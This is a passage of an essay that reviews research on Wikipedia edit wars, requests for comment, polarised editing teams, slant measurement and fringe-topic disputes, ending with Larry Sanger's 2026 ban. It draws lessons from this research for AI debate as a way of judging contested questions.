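Here ε is the editors' tolerance and μ is the fraction of the gap that each move closes. Suppose the article is at 0.5, ε is 0.1 and μ is 0.2. Ruth, at 0.9, can't accept the article and moves it to 0.58. Omar, at 0.55, finds 0.58 acceptable, so he leaves the text alone and shifts his own view to 0.556.

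With a fixed group of editors, the simulation always ends in agreement. Sooner or later, Ruth will by chance make several edits in a row and bring the article within her tolerance. She then stops editing, her opinion starts to drift towards the article's, and the range of opinions narrows. With many editors and small moves, this can take an astronomically long time. With medium-sized moves, the article swings between the camps and quickly settles, often near one of the extremes.

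In the model by Török and colleagues, conflict becomes permanent only if new editors keep arriving. Editors left at random and were replaced by people with random opinions, about four in each round of edits. When only the tolerance was changed, a value of 0.47 produced an early conflict followed by a long peace. At 0.46, short truces alternated with conflicts, and at 0.44 the conflict never stopped. These small differences matter because they change how many newcomers object. If the article is at 0.5, about 6 per cent of newcomers find it intolerable when the tolerance is 0.47, and 12 per cent when it is 0.44. Conflict becomes permanent once new objectors arrive faster than the group can absorb them.

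Iñiguez, Török and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment*, also matched the lengths of quiet periods in the simulation to those in real articles, but they tuned the settings to get this match. They acknowledge that real editors differ in tolerance and activity. The simulation shows that turnover and intolerance would be enough to produce the three patterns, but not that they did, since other causes might produce the same curves.

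The model also contains no facts, so no one in it has better evidence than anyone else, yet its disputes settle, return or go on forever much like those on Wikipedia. That a real dispute settled is therefore no evidence that the better argument won. Yasseri makes the related point that the final text may match neither the editors' range of views nor the truth. In later simulations, banning the most extreme editors delayed agreement, because their edits had helped to break a deadlock over the article.

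The unending disputes are less worrying for AI debate than they seem, because no newcomers can arrive to reopen the question. But agreement can come from the way people interact, regardless of the evidence, and that concern also applies to AI debate.

### When editors ask for a ruling

Requests for comment leave a clearer record, because many end in a written decision. An uninvolved editor, known as the closer, reads the discussion, summarises it and states the result. Like the judge in an AI debate, the closer takes no part in the argument.

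*Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes a 2018 study, led by Jane Im, of 7,316 requests for comment from 2011 to 2017. The average request drew 34 comments from 12 people, more than half of whom had never edited that talk page before. The researchers could determine how 7,087 of the requests ended. Closers ruled on 58 per cent of these, and editors ended another 9 per cent informally, for instance because everyone agreed. The remaining 33 per cent went stale, which means that a bot took down the notice after 30 days without activity.

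To find out why, the team read 40 requests that no closer had ruled on and interviewed ten of the most active closers. Some requests had a vague or biased opening question. In others, a few participants bickered so much that newcomers stayed away. Still others were about subjects that interested hardly anyone. In four of the 40, the answer was already obvious, so the third of requests that went stale probably includes some disputes that had in effect been resolved.

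Closers also avoided hard cases. One said of a long discussion, "I couldn't make heads or tails of it". Another had ruled on a dispute between two large factions, and people held that ruling against them when they later applied for a role on the site. Because closers choose their cases, the requests that end in a ruling are probably easier than the rest, and a study of rulings alone would make the process look better than it is. A judge in an AI debate doesn't normally choose the questions, so a judge given a hard discussion would have to guess or report low confidence.

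Nobody has checked how often the closers were right. Editors keep a list of challenged rulings, which had 80 entries by mid-2017. Of these, 40 per cent stood and 25 per cent were changed. But they make up only about 1 per cent of all the requests, and people had a reason to challenge them, so they are weak evidence of the usual error rate.

### What editors argue with

Some disputes are about whether an article should cite a particular scientific paper. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which at least two editors added or removed the same paper three or more times within a week. They found 2,221 such disputes, involving 3,514 papers, in English articles created since 2018. Political science, medicine and history were among the most affected fields, and mathematics and engineering were among the least.

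Editors were more likely to dispute free papers than paywalled ones. For newly published papers, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, after allowing for field and how often researchers had cited them, and the gap narrowed as papers aged. This may be because editors challenge what they can check, which would fit the hope that debaters will expose weak evidence when both sides can see it. But free papers may also deal with more controversial subjects, and a challenge isn't necessarily sound.

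Most of these disputes ended within three days. Yang and colleagues suggest that editors may agree faster because they regard scientific papers as authoritative, but they did not look at talk pages, where some of the arguments may have continued. A 2019 study of ancestry and choice of partner in Latin America caused eleven disputes, the most of any paper. Editors weighed it against the CIA World Factbook and an opinion survey, and argued over what its genetic findings meant for how people classify populations by race. The paper's relevance was much harder to settle than its contents, which anyone could check.

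Most of the articles with the highest M are not ones where editors fight over research. The article on Jesus has an M of more than eight million, but Yang and colleagues found only five disputes over scientific papers in it.

*Edit Wars* (Buchanan, Ruebottom and Riaz, 2026) follows one long argument over how Wikipedia's article on capitalism should treat inequality. Emotional appeals, which can help a cause elsewhere, hurt it here, as did some characteristics of the people making the case. New ways of describing inequality gained support when social movements outside Wikipedia had prompted others to produce material that editors could use. Adding qualifiers that made a claim easier for opponents to accept also helped. Ruth might have more success with "some historians argue that the United Nations has failed" than with her original sentence.

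A debate judge might welcome the failure of emotional appeals. The influence of outside movements is harder to assess, because they may have drawn attention to research that the article had neglected, or they may simply have been better at getting their views published. The argument on the talk page would have gone the same way in either case, because Wikipedia's editors work with whatever others have published.

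### Quiet articles

Suppose three articles about peacekeeping have each gone five years without a mutual revert. The first is accurate and well sourced, and nobody has found a reason to change it. The second contains a serious error, but hardly anyone reads it. A like-minded group controls the third and removes every criticism, and the critics give up after one attempt, so no mutual revert occurs.

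All three have the same flat line, so a researcher can't tell them apart using M. The researcher would have to compare each article with its sources and find out which editors had tried to change it and then left.

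## Do articles written by opponents turn out better?

Revert counts measure how much editors fought, not how good the article was. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) compared the quality grades of about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles with the political mix of their editors. Articles with editors from both left and right tended to have higher grades. This could encourage supporters of AI debate, but the difference is much smaller than the paper's headline figure suggests, and the study did not measure accuracy.

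The articles came from a copy of Wikipedia made in December 2016. About 21,000 were on American politics, 162,000 on social issues such as homelessness, and 50,000 on science.

### Scoring editors and articles

Most editors don't tell Wikipedia how they vote, so Shi and colleagues inferred their politics from what they wrote. They treated every article in Wikipedia's category for liberalism in the United States as liberal, and every article in the matching category for conservatism as conservative. An editor who added more text to conservative articles counted as more conservative, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative):

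p = (X + a) / (K + a + b)

score = 2p − 1

Here K is the number of bytes (roughly, characters) that the editor added to conservative and liberal articles combined, and X is the number added to conservative ones. The constants a and b keep the scores of editors who have written little close to zero. Suppose both constants are 1,000. If Ruth has added 3,000 bytes to conservative articles and 1,000 to liberal ones, her score is 0.33. If Omar has added only 30 bytes, all to a liberal article, his score is −0.01.

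The researchers called the editors of an article a team, and defined its polarisation as the variance of their scores (the average squared distance from the team's mean). Four imaginary teams show how this works:

| Team | Editors' scores | Mean | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Four conservatives | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Four casual editors | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
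| One partisan, three casual editors | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The last team comes close to the study's average of 0.074, although its only partisan has no opponent.

Shi and colleagues measured the articles' quality with software that predicts each article's grade, from Stub to Featured Article. The software gives the same grade as human reviewers 62.9 per cent of the time and is within one grade 90.7 per cent of the time. Long articles with many edits tend to get higher grades whoever writes them, so the researchers used regression, a statistical method that in effect compares articles of similar length, with similar numbers of edits and editors and similarly experienced teams. They also adjusted for how far each team as a whole leaned to one side.

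### How big the difference is

According to the paper's regression table, a one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.88 for articles on politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.79 for science. The paper's text gives 18.57 for politics and 1.90 for science, but the differences are too small to matter here.

Nineteen times the odds sounds enormous, but no real article could show a one-unit increase. It would take a team whose editors all had the same score to one split evenly between −1 and 1. The most polarised team in the data scored 0.822, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams typically differ, was only 0.048. A rise of 0.04 is more realistic:

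18.88^0.04 ≈ 1.12

| Subject | Odds multiplied by, for a rise of 1 | For a rise of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18.88 | 1.12 |
| Social issues | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| Science | 1.79 | 1.02 |

If a politics article has a 50 per cent chance of reaching at least a C, a similar article with a team 0.04 more polarised would have a 53 per cent chance. For articles on social issues and science, the same difference would raise the chance by less than one percentage point.

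This calculation assumes that the researchers entered polarisation into the regression in its original units. Two details suggest that they did, though they don't say so outright. They write of a "1-unit increase", and the coefficient from their test for a curved relationship, −12.66, would be implausibly large if one unit meant one standard deviation.

The average polarisation of teams editing politics articles rises from 0.042 for stubs to 0.061 for Start articles, 0.084 for C and 0.102 for B, then levels off at 0.097 for Good Articles and 0.102 for Featured Articles. Mixed teams are therefore more common behind decent political articles than behind stubs, but no more common behind excellent articles than behind decent ones. The average for stubs is lower partly because a stub with a single editor has a polarisation of zero by definition.

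The regression could also understate the benefit of disagreement, because comparing articles of equal length leaves out any improvement from the material opponents add.

AI debaters take opposite sides far more completely than most Wikipedia editors do, so the most polarised teams are the closest comparison. Shi and colleagues found that the benefit of polarisation shrank as polarisation rose, but would turn into harm only at a level that 95 per cent of teams never reached. Among the 5 per cent most polarised teams, they found no clear relationship between polarisation and article quality. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a benefit as large as the one for all teams or a harm of similar size.

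### Whether the scores measure politics

Someone who writes a lot about conservatives is not necessarily conservative. *Finding Wisdom in Politically Polarized Crowds*, the researchers' account of the project, reports that many Wikipedians expected liberals to correct conservative pages and conservatives to correct liberal ones.

To check their scores, Shi and colleagues asked 500 editors about their politics. Of the 118 who replied, more than half lived outside the United States, which left 28 usable answers about party. The researchers had to interpret seven of these, such as "In between Libertarian and Republican". The correlation between the answers and the scores was 0.35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone using the scores to tell a Democrat from a Republican would be right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

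With so few people, the correlation could be due to chance. If the scores had nothing to do with party, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would turn up about 7 per cent of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper (2017). In a second survey, editors said how liberal or conservative they were. The 41 usable answers gave a correlation of 0.25. Seven respondents called themselves extremely liberal, and none extremely conservative.

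*Jointly They Edit*, a study of Democrats and Republicans on Wikipedia, gives the sceptics some support. The 100 articles that Democrats edited most included 15 liberal and 15 conservative ones, while the 100 that Republicans edited most included 7 liberal and 17 conservative ones. By this count, only Republicans favoured their own side's pages. But the count covers only the most-edited articles and leaves out how much text each editor added, so it doesn't test the scores directly.

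If the scores were simply inaccurate, the relationship with quality would probably look weaker than it is. But the scores may be measuring knowledge of politics, because an editor can get a score far from zero only by writing a lot about American politics. A polarised team is therefore likely to include people who know the subject well, which may be why its articles are better. The regression controls for editors' total number of edits, but that does not distinguish a specialist in politics from someone who has corrected thousands of spelling mistakes. Specialist knowledge could also explain why the relationship is strongest for political articles.

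The researchers could score only 1.5 per cent of the editors who worked on social issues and 4.3 per cent of those who worked on science, because the rest had never edited a political article.

Shi and colleagues also scored editors a second way, giving less weight to articles that attract both sides. This changed the score of the Ronald Reagan article, for example, from fully conservative to almost neutral. Articles by polarised teams still had higher grades. Articles by teams that leaned to one side had lower grades under the original scores, but did no worse than others under the new ones. The evidence that a range of views goes with better articles is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two sides need to be balanced.

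### What mixed teams did on talk pages

To find out why mixed teams might do better, Shi and colleagues analysed the talk pages of 205,744 articles. The most polarised third of teams discussed a 5.6 per cent narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, on the researchers' measure, but used a 23.4 per cent more varied vocabulary. The researchers took this to mean that opponents concentrated on the points they disagreed about and described them in competing ways. Polarised teams also had longer discussions, with fewer comments that software identified as abusive. They cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research.

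The researchers then estimated how much each of these differences contributed to the link between polarisation and quality. The narrower range of topics accounted for more than a third of the link, longer discussion and less abuse for about a fifth each, varied vocabulary for 16 per cent, and citing policies for 6 per cent.

That last figure seems to conflict with what the researchers said about rules. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, Teplitskiy says the work suggests that more "oversight and bureaucracy can be highly beneficial for content". He may be right, since rules can affect people who never cite them. An editor who knows that Wikipedia forbids original research may look for a source before writing. But the same policies applied to every article in the study, so comparing the articles cannot show what would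 have happened without those policies.

The breakdown also assumes that a team's political mix shapes its discussion, which in turn shapes the article. But an abusive talk page could instead shape the team, by putting people off joining and so keeping it one-sided. The simple correlation between polarisation and abuse is also weak, at −0.05, so knowing how polarised a team is would hardly help predict how civil its talk page is.

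Some of the editors surveyed described cases that fit the researchers' explanation. One recalled an intense conflict over a page about homosexuality but said it had left the article "in a better state". Another described a dispute over the meaning of "refugee", which the editors settled with legal arguments. Conflicts between a lone editor and a like-minded group were more bitter and often ended in bans. AI debate avoids this imbalance by giving each side one debater and the same number of turns.

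### Articles that librarians checked

None of these results shows that mixed teams got more facts right. In Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Teplitskiy says that quality meant being "readable, comprehensive, pitched at the right level, well-sourced", among other things. But the same article says the work of mixed teams had "higher accuracy or completeness". The grading software does not check facts, so its scores cannot support the claim about accuracy.

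For *Information Quality in Wikipedia* (2011), Arazy, Nov and colleagues chose 96 articles from 2006 at random within six broad subject areas. Students compared each article with other sources and wrote reports listing ten pieces of evidence that supported or contradicted it. Three senior librarians then used these reports and their own research to judge the article's accuracy, completeness, objectivity and presentation. They discussed their ratings and agreed on a single score out of seven for each article, and the average was 4.4.

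Three other people read the talk pages and rated how much the editors disagreed about the content. Arazy and colleagues also measured each group's diversity by how little its members' work on other articles overlapped. A group whose members otherwise edited articles on history, chemistry and football would count as diverse even if they all voted the same way.

In groups of average diversity, more disagreement went with lower quality. Allowing for the article's length, age and number of editors, an increase of one standard deviation in conflict went with a drop of 0.42 standard deviations in the librarians' score. In more diverse groups, disagreement did less harm. Very roughly, the figures imply that it began to help in groups about one standard deviation more diverse than average. The researchers argued that people with different knowledge make each other re-examine their assumptions, while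 people who know the same things have less to gain from an argument.

These results are fragile, however. Before any adjustment, articles with more conflict scored higher, with a correlation of 0.24. Larger groups had both more conflict and better articles, so conflict appears harmful only after adjusting for the number of editors and other factors. With only 96 articles, it is hard to separate such closely related influences.

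The librarians' check is better evidence than a count of footnotes, but it does not establish whether argument makes articles more accurate. The librarians were not specialists in the subjects, and they gave each article a single score, which could be high for a clear and complete article with a few errors. Most of the articles were also fairly peaceful, with an average conflict rating of about two out of seven. Testing accuracy directly would require specialists to check individual claims in contested articles and in comparable quiet ones, without knowing which articles were contested, and to look for important facts that the editors had left out.

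### Arguments about content, people and procedure

The harm that Arazy and colleagues found may come from disagreements about content turning personal or procedural. Their follow-up, *Stay on the Wikipedia task* (2013), also examined 96 articles and separated these three kinds of conflict. If Omar objects that no source draws the conclusion in Ruth's sentence about the United Nations, they disagree about content. The conflict becomes personal if he also calls her a propagandist, and procedural if they start arguing about whether she has broken the three-revert rule.

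Arazy and colleagues found that disagreements about content did damage when they escalated into personal attacks or turned into arguments about procedure. Arguing over who broke which rule takes time that editors could have spent looking for sources, such as a historian's work.

This need not conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that polarised teams cite policies more often and write better articles. The policies cited most by the editors they studied, on neutrality and original research, are about what an article may say. Omar would cite the policy on original research to object to Ruth's sentence, whereas citing the rule on edit warring would move the discussion to her behaviour. A count of policy citations mixes these two uses, which may be one reason it explains so little of the difference in quality.

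### Mixed interests and opposed camps

A much larger study gives some support to the idea that diversity makes conflict less harmful. In *Team diversity, polarization, and productivity in online peer-production*, Lerner and Lomi analysed 4.2 million articles on the English Wikipedia. Like Arazy and colleagues, they counted a team as diverse if its members mostly worked on different articles. They measured quality by the Featured Article label, which human reviewers award, so their results did not depend on grading software.

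An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with about 49 per cent higher odds of an article being featured, after adjusting for its length, age, references and many other characteristics. Counting Good Articles as well lowered the figure to about 11 per cent. The benefit was above average for religion and almost absent for mathematics. Mathematicians may need outsiders' perspectives less, though the study does not test this.

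Lerner and Lomi also looked at whether editors had split into two camps. Suppose Omar and Lena both keep undoing Ruth's work. If they are on the same side, they should leave each other's text alone. The more closely a team's edits follow this pattern, the more the team resembles two opposed camps. The pattern was about 9 per cent weaker on featured articles than on similar articles that were not featured. Among teams one standard deviation more diverse than average, the difference almost disappeared.

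The researchers called this pattern polarisation too, but it differs from what Shi and colleagues measured. A team of liberals and conservatives could work together without undoing each other's edits, and a team of only liberals could split into camps over how to treat a minor politician. A range of political views may therefore help an article, while a division into camps may harm it.

These findings are only a loose analogy for AI debate. An AI debate always has two camps, but Lerner and Lomi's discouraging result about camps may not carry over, because camps on Wikipedia, unlike AI debaters, have to agree on a text and can undo each other's work. The benefit of diversity is harder to reproduce in AI debate, because two copies of the same AI system have the same knowledge and may share the same blind spots, even when they argue for opposite answers.

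### Who ends up editing together

Editors chose which of these articles to work on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to work with political opponents may differ from those who avoid them, and that randomly assembled teams might not show the same benefit. They argue that Wikipedia limits this problem because it has only one article on each topic. Anyone who wants to influence what readers learn about climate change has to deal with that article's other editors. But people who decide this isn't worth the trouble can write about something else.

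Some topics also attract a wider range of people than others. In *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors*, Oeberst and Ridderbecks (2024) expected an article on a country's highest mountain to draw a larger share of editors from that country than an article on gravity. In politics, the articles that attract both sides tend to be about famous people and events, which also have more published sources to draw on. An article about a president could therefore have a more mixed team and be better than one about a state legislator, even if the editors' arguments did nothing to improve it. Controlling for length and the number of edits removes some of this difference, but probably not all.

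Shi and colleagues did rule out one alternative explanation for the higher grades, which is that administrators often protect contentious articles. When the researchers controlled for whether an article had ever been protected, the link between polarisation and quality hardly changed.

People who stay on Wikipedia may also be unusually willing to cooperate. Teplitskiy suggests in the University of Chicago article that the site's public commitment to consensus could attract such people and deter others. AI debaters don't choose whether to take part, so if Wikipedia's mixed teams do well because uncooperative people stay away, their success is a poor guide to what happens when developers train two systems to beat each other.

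Another problem is that a team includes everyone with a political score who had worked on the article by December 2016, whether or not they were ever active at the same time. If Omar argued with Ruth for a week in 2009 and never came back, he would still add to the article's polarisation seven years later. They would count as opponents who had produced an article together, even if Ruth had written every word that remained.

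## Do opponents change their minds or leave?

To find out whether Ruth persuaded Omar or he gave up, researchers have to follow individual editors over time and see whether their edits change or stop. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2021) did this for articles on American politics in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*. They found that 80 to 90 per cent of the movement towards the middle came from changes in who was editing, and the rest came from editors moderating their own views.

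### Measuring slant from phrases

Slant is how far a text leans towards one political side, and researchers can estimate it from the phrases a writer chooses. In Congress, Republicans tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used such differences in 2010 to rate newspapers. Their method weights each phrase by how closely its use in Congress follows the speaker's politics, then uses the phrases in a text to place that text on the same political scale as the speakers.

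A Wikipedia article's slant score is negative if the article leans Democratic and positive if it leans Republican. Bias is the absolute value of that score, so two articles at −0.4 and 0.4 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.4.

The method can process tens of thousands of articles, but it measures only their vocabulary. An article explaining that Republicans call the estate tax a death tax would seem to lean slightly Republican, and an article full of errors could score zero for slant.

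### Wikipedia against Britannica

Some subjects have a more partisan vocabulary than others, even when people write about them fairly. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) accounts for this by comparing Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica, which relies on experts, one topic at a time. Greenstein and Zhu collected the Wikipedia articles that contained the word "Republican" or "Democrat" in June 2012, dropped those about other countries, and looked for Britannica articles on the same subjects. They found 3,918 pairs, 73 per cent of them with identical titles. A partisan subject should affect both articles in a pair, so the researchers could tell which leaned further without defining a perfectly neutral article.

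Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats than Britannica's did and had more bias overall. But they were also longer, and the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias per word.

The gap in bias was smaller for articles with more revisions, and among heavily revised articles it was statistically negligible. We would expect this pattern if argument reduces bias. But Greenstein and Zhu compared different articles at one point in time, rather than following the same articles as editors revised them. Heavily revised articles may also cover better-documented subjects, which could explain the smaller gap.

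Revision could reduce bias without changing anyone's mind. Greenstein and Zhu cite a dispute over gun control in which two camps of Wikipedia editors agreed on wording for each point of view, although neither had persuaded the other. They also suggest that passionate advocates may start an article and people with milder views may revise it later.

Revision also does not reach every article. *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) found that articles with more contributors were more neutral, but that this effect did not shape many articles. It also found that Wikipedia's political coverage as a whole had been moving from left to right. According to The Signpost, Wikipedia's internal newspaper, this happened mainly because editors created new articles with a Republican slant, while most existing articles changed only mildly.

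### How a group can moderate when nobody in it does

The same thing can happen to a group of editors. Suppose five people work on an article about taxation:

| Editor | Slant in the first year | Slant in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.0 | Has left |
| Omar | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lena | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ines | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average bias | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Average bias has fallen by more than a third, although nobody has changed their views. If Omar had also moved from −0.4 to −0.3, average bias would have fallen further, to 0.225. Ruth's departure would then account for 0.15 of the 0.175 drop, or 86 per cent, about the share that Greenstein, Gu and Zhu found on Wikipedia.

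The average slant, however, went from close to neutral (0.08) in the first year to −0.15 without Ruth. The group is less extreme without her but leans further to one side. A fall in average bias can therefore hide the loss of one side's only strong advocate.

Greenstein, Gu and Zhu had at first put more weight on learning. In *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (2016), they studied 70,305 articles with nearly 2.9 million contributors, and scored each contributor's slant by the average effect of their edits, so someone who usually moved articles towards Republican phrases had a Republican slant. Slanted contributors were on average 8 per cent more likely to edit an article with the opposite slant than one with their own. Contributors also became less slanted with experience, especially if they had worked on very biased articles. The 2021 paper separated this change from changes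 in who took part, and found that changes in who took part mattered far more.

The tendency to edit articles from the other side is encouraging because it means that opponents meet, but some of this tendency could come from how the researchers scored contributors. If a person with no strong views makes a single edit, removing "death tax" from an article, the edit moves the article to the left, and the person would look like a Democrat working on a Republican article. Greenstein and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of contributions come from people who make only one.

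The researchers also used a simple model to show that a large crowd need not be neutral. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between −D on the left and R on the right, and an article's slant is the average of all contributions. As the number of contributors grows, the slant approaches:

(R − D) / 2

If D is 1 and R is 1.5, the article settles at 0.25 no matter how many people edit it. Having more editors makes the result steadier, but the result is neutral only if the two sides' opinions extend equally far from neutral.

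The 2021 paper reports evidence that meeting extreme contributors from the other side helped drive some people away and make others more moderate. It recommends encouraging confrontation between distinct viewpoints. It also cautiously suggests letting the most biased contributors leave if more moderate people can replace them. That condition was not met in the example, where nobody replaced Ruth and the group ended up further from neutral.

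### Editors who lost early and left

Greenstein, Gu and Zhu could measure when editors contributed less but could not determine why. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (American Political Science Review, 2023), Steinsson looked for the reasons in disputes over pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism.

Steinsson chose 63 articles on subjects that people had publicly linked to fringe ideas, and read the opening section of each as it stood at the end of every year up to 2020. He placed each version in one of five categories:

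| Category | How the opening treats the fringe view |
|---|---|
| Fringe normalisation | Presents it as legitimate, without criticism |
| Teach the controversy | Presents an open dispute: A says one thing, B another |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise but lets supporters reply |
| Identification | Says that the scientific community rejects it, but gives supporters some space |
| Fringe-busting | States as fact that it is wrong and explains why |

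The articles moved down this table over the years, and none moved up. The homeopathy article once described what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. Newer articles tended to start further down the table.

To explain the change, Steinsson used process tracing, which means reconstructing events from records to check whether each step happened as a theory predicts. He read the articles' talk pages, noticeboard discussions, Arbitration Committee rulings and the histories of individual editors. He divided the editors involved into an anti-fringe camp and a pro-fringe camp. Both appealed to the neutrality rule. The pro-fringe camp thought it required articles to attribute every contested claim and use a wide range of sources, while the anti-fringe camp thought articles should rely on the strongest sources and state those sources' findings as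 fact.

The anti-fringe camp won important early disputes. Arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 led to penalties for editors on both sides, but mainly for prolific members of the pro-fringe camp. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical claims, which gave the anti-fringe camp more rules to cite.

Each victory made the next one easier. The winners stayed and gained experience, which matters because Wikipedia has so many rules, and some became administrators. Outnumbering opponents also helped, because three editors who agree can together make nine reverts in a day without breaking the three-revert rule, while a lone opponent can make only three. Once editors had ranked news outlets by reliability, people who relied on low-ranked outlets found it harder to support their claims. In 2017 editors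 voted to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source for facts, and over the next four years they did the same to 38 other sources.

Some members of the losing, pro-fringe camp kept editing against consensus until administrators banned them, some left or edited less, and others adapted to the new reading of the rules. Those who retired often complained of bias and hostility, or said it was pointless to fight what they called a cabal. One editor, with about 65,000 edits, blamed "unequal treatment of editors based on politics". Editors outside that camp gave different reasons for retiring.

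These histories could be misleading, because Steinsson found some of the editors through disciplinary cases, where bans are bound to be common. So he also sampled hotly contested votes on how the neutrality rule applied to fringe subjects, and looked up what later happened to the voters. Pro-fringe voters left at a higher rate than anti-fringe voters. Steinsson adds that many of the pro-fringe voters who left had been highly prolific, while many of the anti-fringe voters who left had never edited much.

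A fairly small number of departures can have a large effect because a change on Wikipedia usually needs the support of about two-thirds of editors, according to Steinsson, with arguments that show knowledge of the rules. Suppose 60 editors want to stop using a newspaper as a source and 40 want to keep it, so the proposal fails. If 5 supporters of the proposal and 15 opponents then leave, the next vote is 55 to 25, or 69 per cent, and the proposal passes even though nobody has changed their mind. Steinsson thinks something like this happened with the Daily Mail. Editors had argued about unreliable sources for nearly a decade, but by 2017 many of those who had blocked earlier proposals had left.

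### Other explanations for the change

The articles had been changing gradually since long before 2016, which counts against one explanation Steinsson considered, that Donald Trump's election, the Brexit referendum and the spread of fake news websites had made editors stricter. Editors might also have changed their attitudes slowly along with the rest of society. Steinsson found that some did, but many in both camps voted the same way for years.

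Wikipedia's articles have to reflect their sources, so the articles may have changed because the sources did. Steinsson replies that the sources did not all move in the same direction on every subject. For example, opponents of climate science stopped denying that the planet was warming and began to dispute how much of the warming people had caused, and Wikipedia's editors left out or rebutted the new arguments too. He also doubts that newcomers with different views changed the articles, because new editors had to adapt to the rules or face sanctions. Later editors were probably not much more expert than early ones, since many early editors of pages on pseudoscience said they were scientists or had advanced degrees.

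Wikipedia's written rules did not guarantee this outcome, since the Croatian edition had the same core rules but came to lend credibility to pseudohistory.

The evidence that opponents left is stronger than the evidence that their leaving caused the change. Steinsson could not observe what would have happened if the losing editors had stayed. The Signpost points out that his published data do not include his classification of individual editors, so other researchers cannot easily check it. His camps also mix scientific and political views, though an editor could favour lower taxes and still reject homeopathy. He describes the pro-fringe camp as more supportive of conservatism, pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and The Signpost found little justification for grouping conservatism with the other two.

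This affects how to interpret the change in the articles. Steinsson describes it as Wikipedia's shift from a dubious source to an increasingly reliable one. That conclusion is reasonable for homeopathy, because the evidence against homeopathy is strong. But he categorizes articles by how firmly they reject a view, and firmer rejection makes an article more accurate only if the view is wrong. Deciding whether to call someone an "extremist" takes judgement as well as evidence.

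### Sanger's criticism of consensus

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and wrote its original neutrality rule, agrees that editors now apply the rule differently, but considers this a betrayal. In *Nine Theses*, he calls consensus an "institutional fiction" that "hides legitimate dissent under a false veneer of unanimity". He writes that opponents were originally meant to agree on a text that set out all their views, without having to agree on the facts. In his account, the side with more senior editors and administrators now usually wins and calls its own position the consensus.

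*Templates and sovereignty*, a study of five language editions, argues that fairly small groups of users created many of Wikipedia's most important rules and claimed that their decisions reflected community consensus. This gives some support to Sanger's description of how editors made rules, but does not show that the rules were bad or that most editors opposed them.

Sanger's main proposals are to:

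- stop making decisions by consensus, and have an elected legislature decide policy
- allow several competing articles on the same topic, each written from a declared point of view
- abolish the list that ranks sources by reliability
- forbid articles to take sides on divisive topics, even if one side dominates in universities or the mainstream press
- make indefinite blocks extremely rare, and require at least three administrators to approve each one
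- publish the real names of the most powerful users.

Sanger also wants to let the public rate articles and to repeal "ignore all rules", a rule he wrote as a joke in 2001.

He supports the proposal on blocks by noting that nearly half of the blocks in a two-week period were indefinite. But administrators also block vandals, so this figure does not measure how often people lose their accounts because of their opinions.

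Competing articles would give dissenters a reason to stay, since nobody could remove their version. But the two sides would no longer have to deal with each other's objections, and Greenstein, Gu and Zhu's results suggest that doing so helps make articles more moderate. A reader would get two cases, each written without an opponent, much like the advice of two consultants.

### The ban of June 2026

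Sanger tried to change Wikipedia from within by proposing WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of editors who would bring more viewpoints to the site. While editors were discussing whether to approve it, he shared a link to the discussion with his roughly 90,000 followers on X. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that one follower asked whether they could still join. Sanger replied that the people who ran Wikipedia might block him if he answered.

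Wikipedia forbids canvassing, or recruiting people to sway a discussion. An administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier. Other editors now proposed a ban, and on 22 June 2026 the administrator who closed the discussion found a "clear consensus" for one.

Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) quote the administrator's reasons in *An exclusive club*. Participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many also thought he had in effect called for outing (revealing the identities of editors who use pseudonyms). Some wanted a milder penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but this did not win consensus. According to DT Next's *Editing ban*, a Wikimedia Foundation press officer also gave canvassing as the reason, not Sanger's long-standing criticism of the site.

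Critics could also object to the procedure. Discussions about bans are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator imposed this ban early. Administrators then lifted it, and one of them restored it about ten hours later, after the 72 hours had passed. Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" run by a mob, without formal charges or any separation between prosecutor and judge.

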